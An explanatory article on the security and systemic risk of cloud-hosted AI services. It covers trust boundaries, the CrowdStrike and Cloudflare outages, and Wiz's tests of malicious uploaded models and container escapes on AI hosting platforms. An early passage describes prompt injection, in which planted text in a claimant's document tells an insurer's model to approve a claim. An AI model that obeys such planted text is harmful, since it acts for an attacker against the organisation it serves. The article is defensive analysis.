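# Security and systemic risk of AI services hosted in the cloud

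## How a hosted AI service works and why its failures spread

A hosted AI service, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an AI model or a product built on one that a company runs on its own or rented cloud machines and customers use over the internet. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of such services, points out that few organisations run large language models themselves because most lack the specialised chips, data and engineers needed. The company that runs the service is the provider, and each customer is a tenant, sharing the provider's machines and software with many others. Sharing keeps the price down, but it also means that a single fault or break-in at the provider can reach thousands of otherwise unrelated organisations.

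### One request, step by step

An insurer might build an assistant for its claims staff on top of a hosted model. A claims handler asks whether a policy covers some water damage. Before anything leaves the insurer, its application assembles the prompt, which is everything the model receives with the request: standing instructions from the insurer's developers, the handler's question, the policy, a plumber's report that the claimant sent in, and the conversation so far. Zhou and colleagues divide a hosted service into five layers and call this layer context assembly. The insurer runs it and can read and change all of it, but the claimant supplies some of the text. Whoever wrote the plumber's report can include a sentence telling the model to approve the claim, and the model receives that sentence in the same run of text as the insurer's instructions. A prompt injection is planted text that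 makes a model follow an attacker in this way.

The application then sends the prompt over an encrypted connection to the provider's API, the interface through which a customer's software submits requests and gets answers. It also sends an access key, a secret string that identifies the insurer's account. A gateway at the provider's end checks the key, applies the account's limits, may screen the text for forbidden content, and starts counting tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. The key doesn't identify who is asking, so a thief with a copy can use the service at the insurer's expense. The design of this interface layer determines whether an outside caller gets only the text of the answer or also the probabilities behind each word. The insurer can see what the provider ran, and how much of it, only through this layer.

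The inference machines behind the gateway are servers whose graphics processors (GPUs) apply the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to the prompt. The serving software processes the insurer's request in a batch with other tenants' requests, because this lowers the cost per answer. It may also keep intermediate results in a prompt cache, and the resulting differences in response time can reveal something about other tenants' prompts. The text normally has to be readable in the machine's memory while the model works on it, so a staff member with enough access rights, or an intruder who obtains them, can read the prompt and alter the answer. Providers can guard against this with confidential computing, which uses hardware meant to shut out even the machine's operator.

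The barriers between tenants on these machines are mostly software. The online course Attacking Cloud Service Providers, in *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, describes a managed AI platform as ordinary shared computing with a thin layer of AI on top, where many customers' containers (sealed-off program environments) run on the same GPU servers and often share a request queue. Some platforms also let customers upload their own models or training jobs. Customer code then runs on the provider's infrastructure, under an identity that the provider issued and the customer never sees.

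Every answer also depends on the model supply layer, which the claims handler's request never passes through. This layer covers the training data, the finished weights, any version the provider has fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular customer, and the software libraries that load them. The provider controls the layer but makes only part of what is in it. One scan of Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, found 91 malicious models and 9 dataset scripts that ran hostile code on loading, according to the review by Zhou and colleagues. Tampering with a component in this layer affects every tenant who later uses it.

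The answer returns through the gateway to the output layer, where the insurer's software may just display it to the handler. If the assistant is an agent, meaning that the model's output triggers further actions, it may approve the payment, so an error in the answer can cost the insurer money.

Copies of the handler's prompts and the model's answers remain after the exchange. The provider may log them for billing or to look for abuse, and the insurer's application will usually keep a history. How safe those copies are depends on what else can reach them. In *How to leverage generative AI in cloud apps*, the security company Wiz says tenants can share one history database if the model cannot query it and the database checks access row by row. If the model can query it, each tenant should have a separate database. By the same reasoning, all tenants can safely share the original model, which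 does not change in use and holds none of their data, but a model fine-tuned on one tenant's files should serve only that tenant. Giving each tenant its own copy of every component would be safer still, but Wiz reserves that for the most sensitive data because of the running cost.

Zhou and colleagues mark five trust boundaries along this route. These are places where data passes between parties with no particular reason to trust each other.

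| Boundary | What passes across it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caller and API | Prompts in; text, probabilities and response times out | A caller extracts parts of the model or its training data |
| Tenant and tenant | Delays that one tenant's requests cause another's | A tenant infers what a neighbour asked |
| Inside the prompt: developer, user, outside text | Words from all three, in one sequence | Outside text overrides the developer's instructions |
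| Customer and provider | Data out; answers and a bill back | The provider reads the data, runs a cheaper model or overcounts |
| Provider and its suppliers | Datasets, weights, software libraries | A supplier's component carries hostile code or a hidden behaviour |

The boundary inside the prompt differs from the others because current models contain no mechanism that enforces it. A database can refuse a query from a user without the right permission, whereas a language model receives the plumber's report and the insurer's instructions as tokens in one sequence. Training can make a model more likely to treat the two differently, but cannot guarantee that it will.

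The boundary between customer and provider has had much less attention. Researchers who audited nine inference providers in mid-2024 found that 11 of 31 endpoints gave output that differed statistically from that of the published weights of the Llama model they advertised. This need not mean fraud, since rounding the weights to save memory would have the same effect, and the figure is two years old. But customers could not have noticed the difference from individual answers, and the test works only where the weights are public. Billing is even harder to check when a model reasons before answering, because the customer pays for hidden tokens, often more than ten times as many as the visible answer contains.

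Customers can take some precautions themselves, such as filtering what they send or limiting what an agent may do. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues assessed, customers can adopt 20 without the provider's help. The other 30 include all ten that use cryptography or special hardware to protect against the provider itself. The exact split is uncertain, because one researcher coded all the studies, a second re-coded a quarter of them, and the two agreed least on questions such as who can deploy a defence. The classification of those ten depends little on judgement, since they run on the provider's machines.

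### What attackers are after

The assets in such a service belong to different parties, which matters when something goes wrong.

- Weights. A copy of the weights is a copy of the model, so a provider that has kept them private loses what it spent on training.
- Training and fine-tuning data. The provider usually gathered the training data. Fine-tuning data often comes from a tenant, and is small and repetitive enough that a model memorises it more readily.
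- Prompts and files. These hold the tenant's business and, very often, personal details of people who never dealt with the provider, such as the claimant with the water damage.
- Credentials. Besides the access keys themselves, this means any passwords and tokens that the service stores in order to reach a customer's other systems.
- Computing time. A thief can use it or resell it, and an attacker can also waste it, for instance by planting text that makes a model reason at length while somebody else pays.

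Zhou and colleagues add the developer's instructions and the model's intended behaviour to their own list of assets, but do not give credentials a separate class. That understates their importance, since a single stolen credential may give access to several of the other assets. However, the owner can cancel a stolen credential within minutes, which is not possible with a stolen copy of the weights or of a claim file.

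### Who answers for what

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under a shared responsibility model. An organisation with its own data centre is responsible for everything in it, and when it moves to the cloud, some of those duties pass to the cloud company. How many depends on what it buys. If it rents bare machines (infrastructure as a service), it keeps most of the work. If it builds on a hosted model through an API (platform as a service), it remains responsible for the application. If it buys a finished product such as Copilot (software as a service), it mainly has to decide who may use the product and with which data. Microsoft, which sells such products, recommends that organisations begin with them because they require the least expertise. That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because customers who rely on finished products can also see less of what keeps them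 safe.

Hosted AI involves more companies than that scheme allows for. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes eight roles, including the company that trained the model, the company that serves it, the cloud platform and the application's developer. Its guiding rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. In one of its examples, a prompt injection gets a customer-service chatbot to reveal personal data from a connected database. The company that trained the model is responsible for how susceptible the model is to prompt injection and for documenting that weakness. The cloud platform is responsible for the isolation between tenants that limits the damage. The application's developer should have prevented the chatbot from accessing the personal data, and the organisation that deployed it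 should have classified the data and prepared a response.

This division of responsibility is clearer than the usual dispute, in which the model company blames the configuration and the application team blames the model. But CoSAI's summary matrix is inconsistent with the rule of one accountable party, because for rented infrastructure it marks every layer as both customer-owned and provider-managed. Companies are also not obliged to accept the responsibilities CoSAI assigns them. The organisation that put the chatbot on its website may still have to answer to the public for it, however responsibility is divided behind it. CoSAI cites a case in which a Canadian court ordered an airline to pay a passenger $812.02 after the airline's chatbot misstated its bereavement policy.

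An inference provider, a company that runs models for other companies' products, lengthens the chain. The models are often open-weight, meaning that their makers publish the weights. Suppose the insurer buys its claims assistant from a software firm instead of building it. The software firm sends the prompts to an inference provider, which runs a laboratory's model on GPUs rented from a cloud company. The claim file passes through the systems of three outside companies, but the insurer may have a contract with only one of them and may not know that the inference provider exists. It also cannot easily confirm which model answered.

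Firms often don't know which software and services they depend on. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (2022), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, reports that insurers have asked policyholders to list the software and services they depend on most, compared the lists with scans of the policyholders' networks, and found many omissions. Two firms can each choose a supplier carefully and still depend on the same third company without knowing it.

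### Why sharing a supplier changes the risk

Systemic risk is the chance that one fault harms many organisations at once because they depend on the same thing. Specialists have not agreed on a definition, and Forscey and colleagues show how much the definition depends on whether the system is a company, an industry or a country. They distinguish two ways that failures spread. In a chain reaction, one component stops, then the organisations that rely on it, then their customers. In contagion, identical copies of a component fail together because they share a flaw. A hosted AI service is vulnerable to both. An outage at the provider sets off a chain reaction, and a bad update to software that every tenant runs works like contagion.

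In *Cyber Risks, Systemic Risks, and Cyber Insurance*, Scheuermann classifies 19 types of cyber risk and describes as systemic only those that arise in networks of standardised, interdependent parts, where a failure can cascade. An employee losing a laptop is not a systemic risk, because the loss does not spread.

A hypothetical example with 1,000 firms illustrates the effect of sharing a supplier. Each firm depends on a supplier with a 2% chance of failing in any given year.

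| Arrangement | Average number of firms failing per year | Chance that all 1,000 fail in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate suppliers, 2% risk each | 20 | Practically nil |
| One shared supplier, 2% risk | 20 | 1 in 50 |
| One shared supplier, 0.5% risk | 5 | 1 in 200 |

With separate suppliers that fail independently, the number of failures varies little from year to year. It falls between 12 and 29 in about 95 years out of 100, and the probability of 100 failures in a year is below one in a trillion trillion trillion. With one shared supplier, the average is still 20 failures a year, but everything stops in one year out of 50 and nothing fails in the others.

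The last row shows the strongest argument for centralising in its simplest form. A shared supplier that is four times safer cuts the average number of failures from 20 to 5, and each firm's yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%. However, a total failure, which was practically impossible with separate suppliers, now has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year.

Whether that is a good trade depends on whether 1,000 failures on one day do more harm than 1,000 failures spread over decades. If the harms just add up, the safer shared supplier is clearly better. But there are reasons to think that simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number of separate ones. Competitors can carry some of a shipping company's cargo when it goes down, but not if they are down too. The specialists who help victims recover are already stretched by routine intrusions, and Forscey and colleagues expect that most victims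 of a simultaneous failure would wait for help. If, for illustration, harm grows with the square of the number of firms down at once, the four-times-safer supplier does about twelve times as much harm in an average year as the 1,000 separate ones. It would have to be nearly 50 times safer than each of them to do no more harm than they do together.

This problem directly affects insurers, whose business assumes that policyholders will not all claim at once. Commuri (2026), in *The State as Tenant*, argues that concentration in the cloud breaks that assumption, so the gap in cover exists not only because the market is young. An outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 lasted 15 to 16 hours, while most policies start paying for lost business only after 8 to 12, and the risk-modelling firm CyberCube thought it could be a "moderate" event for insurers, according to Insurance Edge's *More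 Thoughts on the AWS Outage* (2025).

Some observers are less worried about systemic risk. The insurance broker Lockton, in *Recent outages shine spotlight on systemic cyber risks*, calls it "a largely theoretical concern", and Forscey and colleagues describe a minority who think the danger is smaller and confined to a few sectors and technologies. No cyber event has come near the damage of the 2008 financial crisis, but this is weak evidence for their view because such a record would be likely even if they were wrong. If the chance of a total failure were 1 in 200 a year, the probability of twenty years without one would still be about 90%.

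### Better defended, more often attacked

The figure of "four times safer" was an assumption. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) examines what supports it and what weakens it. Large suppliers can afford security staff that small firms cannot. They also see attacks against many customers and can use what they learn from one to protect the rest. Antivirus software is an older example, since products with more users detect new threats sooner. In one study, antivirus software stopped 62% of malicious programs on first contact and up to another 16.5% within a month. A provider of hosted software can also repair a flaw once, centrally, for every tenant.

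However, size attracts attackers. More people try to break into a large supplier than a small firm because they stand to gain more. Geer and colleagues compare a small firm that repels 75% of attacks with a large provider that repels 99.9%. If each faces one attack, the firm should move to the provider. But if the firm would face one attack on its own and the provider faces many, the provider's chance of repelling all of them falls with each attack (0.999 raised to the number of attacks). After 287 attacks it has dropped to the small firm's 75%, and beyond that the firm is safer on its own. A firm that would otherwise face two attacks has a 56% chance of repelling both, so its break-even point is 575 attacks on the provider.

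The same reasoning applies to the table of 1,000 firms. A supplier that repels 99.9% of attacks has a yearly failure risk of 0.5% if it faces five attacks a year. If it faces twenty, the risk is back to 2%, which cancels its fourfold safety advantage.

These numbers indicate a direction and should not be used as thresholds. The model assumes that attacks are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is unrealistic. A provider that has blocked a technique once will probably block it again, so its chances of avoiding a breach fall more slowly than the formula implies. Attacks also range from a stray phishing email to months of work by a government. And the model leaves out accidents. There is some evidence that size slows repairs as well. In a sample of 300 enterprises, those with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 47 days longer than small ones to patch half of the flaws that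 nobody had yet exploited. Those large enterprises had sprawling systems of their own, so the finding is weaker evidence about a provider that maintains one service for everyone.

Spreading customers over several suppliers makes it less likely that one failure will hit them all. If the 1,000 firms are divided evenly among three suppliers, each with a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, the average number of firms affected stays at 5 a year, but the chance of losing all 1,000 in one year drops from 1 in 200 to 1 in 8 million. Those odds hold only if the three suppliers fail independently. If all three rent their machines from the same cloud company, a failure there takes down all 1,000 firms, and the firms may have had no way of knowing that they shared it. A new supplier may also be less secure than the one it replaces, and Forscey and colleagues warn that more variety makes systems harder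 to monitor.

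## Two security updates that failed for everyone at once: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

A security company uses its connection to each customer to pass on what it has learned from attacks on others. The same connection can deliver a faulty file to every customer at once. That happened in July 2024 at CrowdStrike, which sells software that guards company computers against intruders, and in November 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites.

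### Why security companies pool data and send updates quickly

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, runs a program called the sensor on each of a customer's computers. The sensor records activity such as programs starting and files changing, and reports it to CrowdStrike's cloud service. When CrowdStrike's engineers recognise a new attack technique, they write a description of the behaviour, and the cloud service sends it to other customers' sensors. A technique that an intruder uses to break into a hospital at nine in the morning may therefore no longer work at an insurer by ten. If the description took a week to arrive, the intruder could keep using the technique elsewhere in the meantime.

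CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), a web page for customers, justifies the company's approach by citing speed and the pooled experience of "tens of thousands of enterprises." The company sends out 10 to 12 security updates a day, according to CRN's *‘More Oversight’ Now In Place To Prevent Repeat Of Massive IT Outage*, a report on a September 2024 congressional hearing.

Traffic to its customers' websites passes through Cloudflare's servers, so the company can learn from all of it. A machine-learning model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program), and site owners use the scores to decide which bots to block. Because bot operators change their methods quickly, Cloudflare's systems generate a new configuration file for the model every five minutes and send it to the whole network, as Cloudflare (2025) explained after the outage.

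### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike updates its sensor in two ways. It releases new versions, which contain the code and the machine-learning models. Between versions, it sends out small data files, called channel files, that tell the sensor which behaviours to look for. Channel File 291, the one that failed, held pattern-matching rules written by engineers. The AI models in Falcon, which the company advertises as an AI product, did not cause this outage.

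CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to sensor version 7.11, released that February. This version added a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. Engineers fill in a template's fields to describe a suspicious pattern, and the sensor compares each field with a value taken from the computer's activity. This template was defined with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

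The mismatch caused no harm for more than four months. In the tests and the first four releases of rules for the template, engineers used a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets of rules, and one of them required a specific match in the 21st field. The company's automatic checking program passed the file because it worked from the definition with 21 fields.

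The next time a program on the computer used a named pipe, the sensor looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20 memory addresses, treated whatever was there as an address, and tried to read from it, but the address was invalid. An error like this in an ordinary application usually closes only that application, but CrowdStrike's driver runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

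CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file could reach only Windows computers that were online during that time and had sensor version 7.11 or later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations that run critical services.

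Withdrawing the file stopped new crashes but did not repair the machines that were already down. CrowdStrike's driver loads early during startup so that it can catch malicious software that also loads early. An affected machine could therefore crash again before downloading the corrected file. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart each machine on a wired network, which connects sooner than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to remove the file by hand. For a rented cloud server, this could mean detaching its disk, connecting it to a healthy server, deleting the file and putting the disk back. Machines with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key, and an organisation that kept its keys on a crashed server would have had to repair that server first.

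CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. By 24 July more than 97% of Windows sensors were online compared with the week before the update. By 29 July the figure was about 99%, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include sensors that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in service on 24 July must have been lower. Criminals exploited the delay by sending malware disguised as repair manuals and CrowdStrike updates.

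### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

The Cloudflare outage began when engineers, while tightening the permissions on a database to improve security, deployed a change that let its users see descriptions of more tables. The program that builds the bot model's file regularly queried this database for a list of columns, without specifying which part of the database to search. The query had returned each column once, but after the change it also returned entries from the underlying tables, so the list contained duplicates. Each entry became a feature in the file, meaning a trait that the model uses to judge a request.

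The software on Cloudflare's servers reserves memory for at most 200 features, and the model normally used about 60. The new file contained more than 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled. The software detected that the file was over the limit but had no code to handle the error, so it stopped, and visitors to customers' sites got an error page.

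Some customers still used an older version of the traffic software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Sites with rules to block bots then blocked many ordinary visitors.

Engineers were slow to diagnose the problem partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare was applying the database change gradually, so every five minutes the system produced a good or a bad file depending on whether it had queried an updated part of the database. The repeated failures led engineers to suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time, making an attack seem more likely.

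| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare deploys the database change |
| 11:28 | First errors appear on customers' sites |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem, and engineers start investigating a minute later |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two other Cloudflare services around the failing software, which reduces the impact |
| 13:37 | Work concentrates on restoring an earlier version of the file |
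| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

The text of Cloudflare's post gives 11:20 as the start of the outage, but the post's timeline gives 11:28. The later time fits better with *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), in which ThousandEyes, a company that monitors the internet from outside, recorded failures from about 11:30.

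Cloudflare's post does not name the sites that went down, but dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?*, a technical blog article, lists ChatGPT, X and Spotify among them. Visitors get this kind of error even if the site behind Cloudflare is working, so people who may never have heard of Cloudflare can lose access to a chatbot while the machines that run its model are fine. Cloudflare's customers often couldn't change their settings during the outage, because the login page for its control panel used another Cloudflare product that had also failed.

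### Why the usual precautions did not apply

Both companies already had a safe, staged process for releasing software. CrowdStrike gives each new sensor version to its own staff, early adopters, and then everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Cloudflare starts with its employees' traffic, moves on to free users and then to a growing share of customers, and can automatically reverse a release if errors rise (Cloudflare, 2026). Neither company applied this process to the data files that failed. CrowdStrike customers who had stayed two versions behind still received Channel File 291 if their sensor version was 7.11 or later.

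CrowdStrike correctly stresses that its rules are "configuration data" and not code, but the data determines which parts of the code run. In July 2024, the new rules made the sensor read a value it had never needed before. In November 2025, the large file triggered an error that Cloudflare's code could not handle. At both companies, the faulty code was already in place and had passed through the normal release process.

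| | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty file | Detection rules | Features for a machine-learning model |
| Mismatch | 21 fields, 20 values | More than 200 features, limit of 200 |
| Time until the company stopped sending the file | 78 minutes | About 3 hours after the first errors |
| Time until recovery was nearly complete | 10 days | Under 6 hours |
| Where the software failed | On customers' computers | On Cloudflare's own servers |

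Cloudflare took more than twice as long as CrowdStrike to stop its faulty file but recovered much sooner, because it could replace the file and restart the software on its own servers. In this respect, a fully hosted service is easier to repair than one that installs software on customers' machines, but its customers can do little except wait for the provider to fix it.

### What the outages cost

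The CrowdStrike failure did visible harm, but its financial cost is hard to estimate. Airlines grounded flights, some television channels went off air, and the outage disrupted banks, hospitals and retailers, according to ABC News' *CrowdStrike executive apologizes to Congress for July global tech outage*. CRN reports that experts called it the largest IT outage in history, but this is a judgement about its scale rather than a measurement of losses.

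The most reliable figures count machines and time. CrowdStrike measured how many sensors were online, and Cloudflare measured how many requests ended in errors. Microsoft published its estimate of 8.5 million affected devices the day after the CrowdStrike failure. Neither CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis nor Cloudflare's post-mortem gives a total for customers' losses. Multiplying the number of machines by an average cost would be unreliable, because a crashed airport check-in computer does far more damage than a crashed laptop that nobody needed that day.

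Insurance payments, and insurers' estimates of them, would also be a poor measure of the total harm, because most policies have a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours. The Cloudflare outage ended in less than six hours, so such a policy would have paid nothing for it, however much a customer lost. A company that spent several days repairing computers after the CrowdStrike failure would have passed the waiting period, but its policy would still exclude losses from the first hours. Customers may also recover little from CrowdStrike, whose standard terms limit its liability.

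### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike fixed the specific fault within weeks. It corrected the sensor to supply all 21 values, added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and began testing every field with non-wildcard values. It also hired two outside firms to review its code. The larger change was to send rules out in stages, pausing after each one to look for crashes. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Congress that "we are now treating the content updates as code".

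CrowdStrike reported in *One Year Later* (2025) that the staged system was in operation. Customers could set different schedules for test machines and critical ones, or lock their systems to a particular version of the rules. The sensor could also recognise repeated crashes and put the machine into safe mode, which addresses the main reason recovery took so long in 2024.

SecurityWeek reported in June 2025 that Microsoft had started requiring security companies in its Windows partner programme to release updates gradually. Microsoft also planned to let some of them try running their security products outside the kernel, which limits the damage from a crash. CrowdStrike says it will adopt such features when they work as well as kernel access, which it still considers critical.

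Cloudflare had a second failure before it could fix the cause of the first. On 5 December 2025 its engineers changed a security tool to protect customers against a newly found flaw in React, a widely used package for building websites. The change went to the whole network at once, and 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare failed for about 25 minutes. Two weeks later the company published a plan to release configuration changes in stages, with a deadline of the end of March 2026.

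The repair work then caused another outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers wanted to automate the risky manual task of removing customers' internet addresses from the network when customers asked. Because of a bug, the program requested all such address blocks instead of only those awaiting removal, and began deleting them. It had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 25%, when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Full recovery came just over five hours after the first blocks went down.

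Only a quarter of the blocks went down, which Cloudflare presents as a benefit of applying the change step by step. That is partly right, but no automatic safeguard stopped the program. A person had time to intervene because it was deleting only about 22 blocks a minute. At ten times that speed, it would have deleted all of them in 20 minutes, two minutes before Cloudflare declared an incident.

On 1 May 2026 Cloudflare announced that the programme was complete. Most internal configuration changes now go out in stages and are reversed automatically if something goes wrong. If a server receives a file that it can't read, it is supposed to keep using the previous one. Engineers also have backup ways into 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April. According to Cloudflare, a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the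 system detected it. These measures target the right causes, but the evidence that they work comes almost entirely from Cloudflare.

### How much speed to give up

Staged release can reduce the number of customers that a faulty update takes down. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms with one supplier, a failure at the supplier took down all 1,000. If the supplier tries each update on 1% of its customers first and notices a fault there, only 10 firms go down. However, the other 990 have to wait longer for new protection.

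A rough calculation for CrowdStrike starts with its 11 updates a day, or about 4,000 a year. If one of those would crash 8.5 million computers, sending each update to 1% of machines an hour before the rest would limit the damage to 85,000 computers and spare about 8.4 million. That averages about 2,100 avoided crashes per update. The hour's delay is therefore worthwhile unless it lets attackers do more harm, on average, than crashing 2,100 computers would. If such a fault occurs only once in ten years, the threshold falls to 210.

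These assumptions are only illustrative, and a single break-in can cost a company much more than many crashed computers. But most updates probably don't concern an attack that will reach many customers within the hour. Cloudflare, which had strong reasons to value speed, concluded that near-instant release is "rarely necessary". Staging also doesn't require a company to release fewer updates. Meyers told Congress that CrowdStrike would not slow its pace, and it can keep sending out 10 to 12 updates a day even if each one takes a little longer to reach everybody.

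A trial finds only faults that appear during the trial, on the machines that take part. It would almost certainly have caught the CrowdStrike fault, since computers crashed soon after receiving the file, but it could miss a fault that took a week to appear. A trial also needs participants. CrowdStrike's customers can now choose to be among the first to receive an update or to wait, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). Waiting makes sense for a hospital, but if every customer waited, CrowdStrike could find faults only on its own machines. Customers can also pause the updates, though the non-profit Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warns that this makes the sensor less effective over time.

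Keeping the last working file slows updates less than any of this. If Cloudflare's servers had rejected the oversized file in November, they could have kept using one only minutes old, with bot detection slightly out of date. When no earlier file exists, the company has to decide whether to block traffic or let it through unchecked. Cloudflare chose to let it through for bot detection, which keeps customers' sites online but gives attackers a reason to look for ways to make the check fail.

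## Uploaded models that crossed between customers: the Wiz tests of 2024 and 2025

Any customer of a model hosting platform can upload a dangerous file, whereas the faulty files at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare came from the companies themselves. Platforms such as Hugging Face and Replicate run uploaded models on machines that customers share. In a series of tests, researchers at the security company Wiz signed up as ordinary customers, uploaded malicious models and programs, and tried to reach other customers' data.

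### Why a hosting platform runs strangers' code

A model's weights are numbers, but the file that stores them can also contain instructions that the computer will run. Many models use pickle, the Python programming language's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call any function on the computer. A malicious file can therefore take control of the computer while the model is loading, before anyone uses it.

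*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sorted 15 common formats by the risk that a model file will run code. Pickle and its four close relatives can run any code. The TensorFlow and Keras formats are partly exposed because they allow custom operations. There is no known way to run code through Safetensors, which stores only numbers, or through GGUF and ONNX, which allow only a fixed set of operations. In July 2024, more than 55% of the models the researchers examined on Hugging Face used pickle or a relative.

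Some platforms go further and accept whole programs. Replicate's customers upload a container with the model and its software, and customers of SAP AI Core, a service for building business AI, submit training jobs. These platforms sell the service of running customers' code, so they depend on the barriers around that code.

Containers are the usual barrier between customers, but all the containers on a server share one operating-system kernel, so an attacker who breaks out of one is on the same system as the other customers. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a separate layer of software divides the hardware between the virtual machines. An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get through that layer to reach the others.

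### Three platforms and the boundaries that failed

In the Hugging Face test, published in April 2024, Wiz researchers copied GPT-2, a small open-weight model, and altered the file to run their commands. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and put warnings on dangerous ones, but it still ran those models. When the researchers used their model through the website, they gained control of the container running it.

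From there, the Wiz researchers could reach the service that gives each server in Amazon's cloud its credentials. With those credentials, they could list what else was running in the cluster (a group of servers managed as one) and read stored keys. Wiz calls this a fairly common misconfiguration and recommends a setting that stops containers from reaching the credential service.

The researchers found another weakness in Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts customers' AI applications. The running applications were well isolated, but the system that built them saved the results in a store that many customers shared. Any build could overwrite everything in that store, so an attacker could have replaced other customers' applications with altered versions.

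Wiz's accounts differ on how far the Hugging Face test went. In its full post, Wiz shows that its researchers obtained keys and says these could have given them access to other customers' models. In a short incident entry, Wiz says they did gain that access. The published evidence supports the weaker claim. Hugging Face confirmed the weaknesses and said it had resolved them.

At Replicate, the container kept the researchers away from other programs on the server, but it shared a network connection with a trusted Replicate program that received instructions from a central queue and passed them to the model. This traffic was unencrypted, so the researchers could read it and insert commands into a connection that was already logged in. The queue held many customers' requests. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, an attacker could have reached the prompts and results of every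 Replicate customer. To demonstrate this without touching other customers' data, the researchers diverted a request from a second account of their own, read the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer.

Replicate's staff acknowledged that they had known the internal traffic needed encryption but thought network isolation gave them time to add it, and that they had overlooked the shared connection (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, 2024). Replicate removed the containers' network privileges on 2 February 2024, just over two weeks after Wiz's report, and had encrypted the traffic by 20 February.

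The researchers gained more access in SAP AI Core, even though it had more barriers. SAP did not let their training job run as an administrator, and a filter restricted its network access. But the job could run under the filter's own identity, which was exempt from the restrictions. Behind the filter, several internal services required no password. These included six file stores, which held customers' code and training data in folders labelled by customer, and a tool for installing software, which let the researchers make themselves administrators of the whole cluster.

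That position also exposed the credentials that customers had given AI Core for their other systems. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that the researchers retrieved their own account's keys to Amazon storage, an SAP database and a software registry. A criminal who retrieved other customers' keys could have moved on to systems that SAP doesn't run. SAP fixed the first flaw in February 2024, but Wiz found a way around the fix 12 days later. SAP completed the repair on 15 May, 111 days after the original report.

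Wiz sells cloud security, and Hugging Face has since started using its products, so the company benefits when such findings attract attention. The platforms acknowledged the weaknesses, so their existence is not in doubt. Because Wiz's posts describe tests that succeeded, they cannot show what share of platforms would have withstood such a test.

### One NVIDIA component under many clouds

In the steps Wiz describes at these three companies, the researchers mostly got around the container by using credentials and connections that the platform had left within reach. They next found ways to break out of the container itself. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, free software that gives containers access to a server's GPUs, prepares each container from the outside with high privileges on the server. A mistake in the toolkit can therefore give a hostile container control of the whole machine.

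Wiz reported two such mistakes, catalogued as CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266. In the first, the toolkit checked which files it would share with a container, but the container's contents could change which files those were before the toolkit shared them. The toolkit could then expose the server's entire file system. In the second, a privileged setup program on the server accepted settings from the container, so whoever built the container could influence that program. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the second flaw a severity of 9.0 out of 10.

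NVIDIA released a patch for the first flaw on 26 September 2024, 25 days after Wiz reported it, but the patch was incomplete. According to Wiz, NVIDIA's own security team found the gap. The security company Trend Micro also reported it. Version 1.17.4 of the toolkit closed it. NVIDIA published its security bulletin for the second flaw 59 days after the report.

Wiz estimated that the first flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments. Far fewer were probably easy to attack, because an attacker must first run a malicious container on the server. That step is simple on hosting platforms, which run whatever customers upload.

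*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (2025) describes how Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho used the first flaw at Replicate and at DigitalOcean's Paperspace. At Replicate they broke out of the container, found a password on the server and reached the central queue again. The company had closed the earlier route, but many customers' requests still passed through one queue. At DigitalOcean, credentials on the server let them list more than 700 machines and would have given them access to customers' models, source code and secrets.

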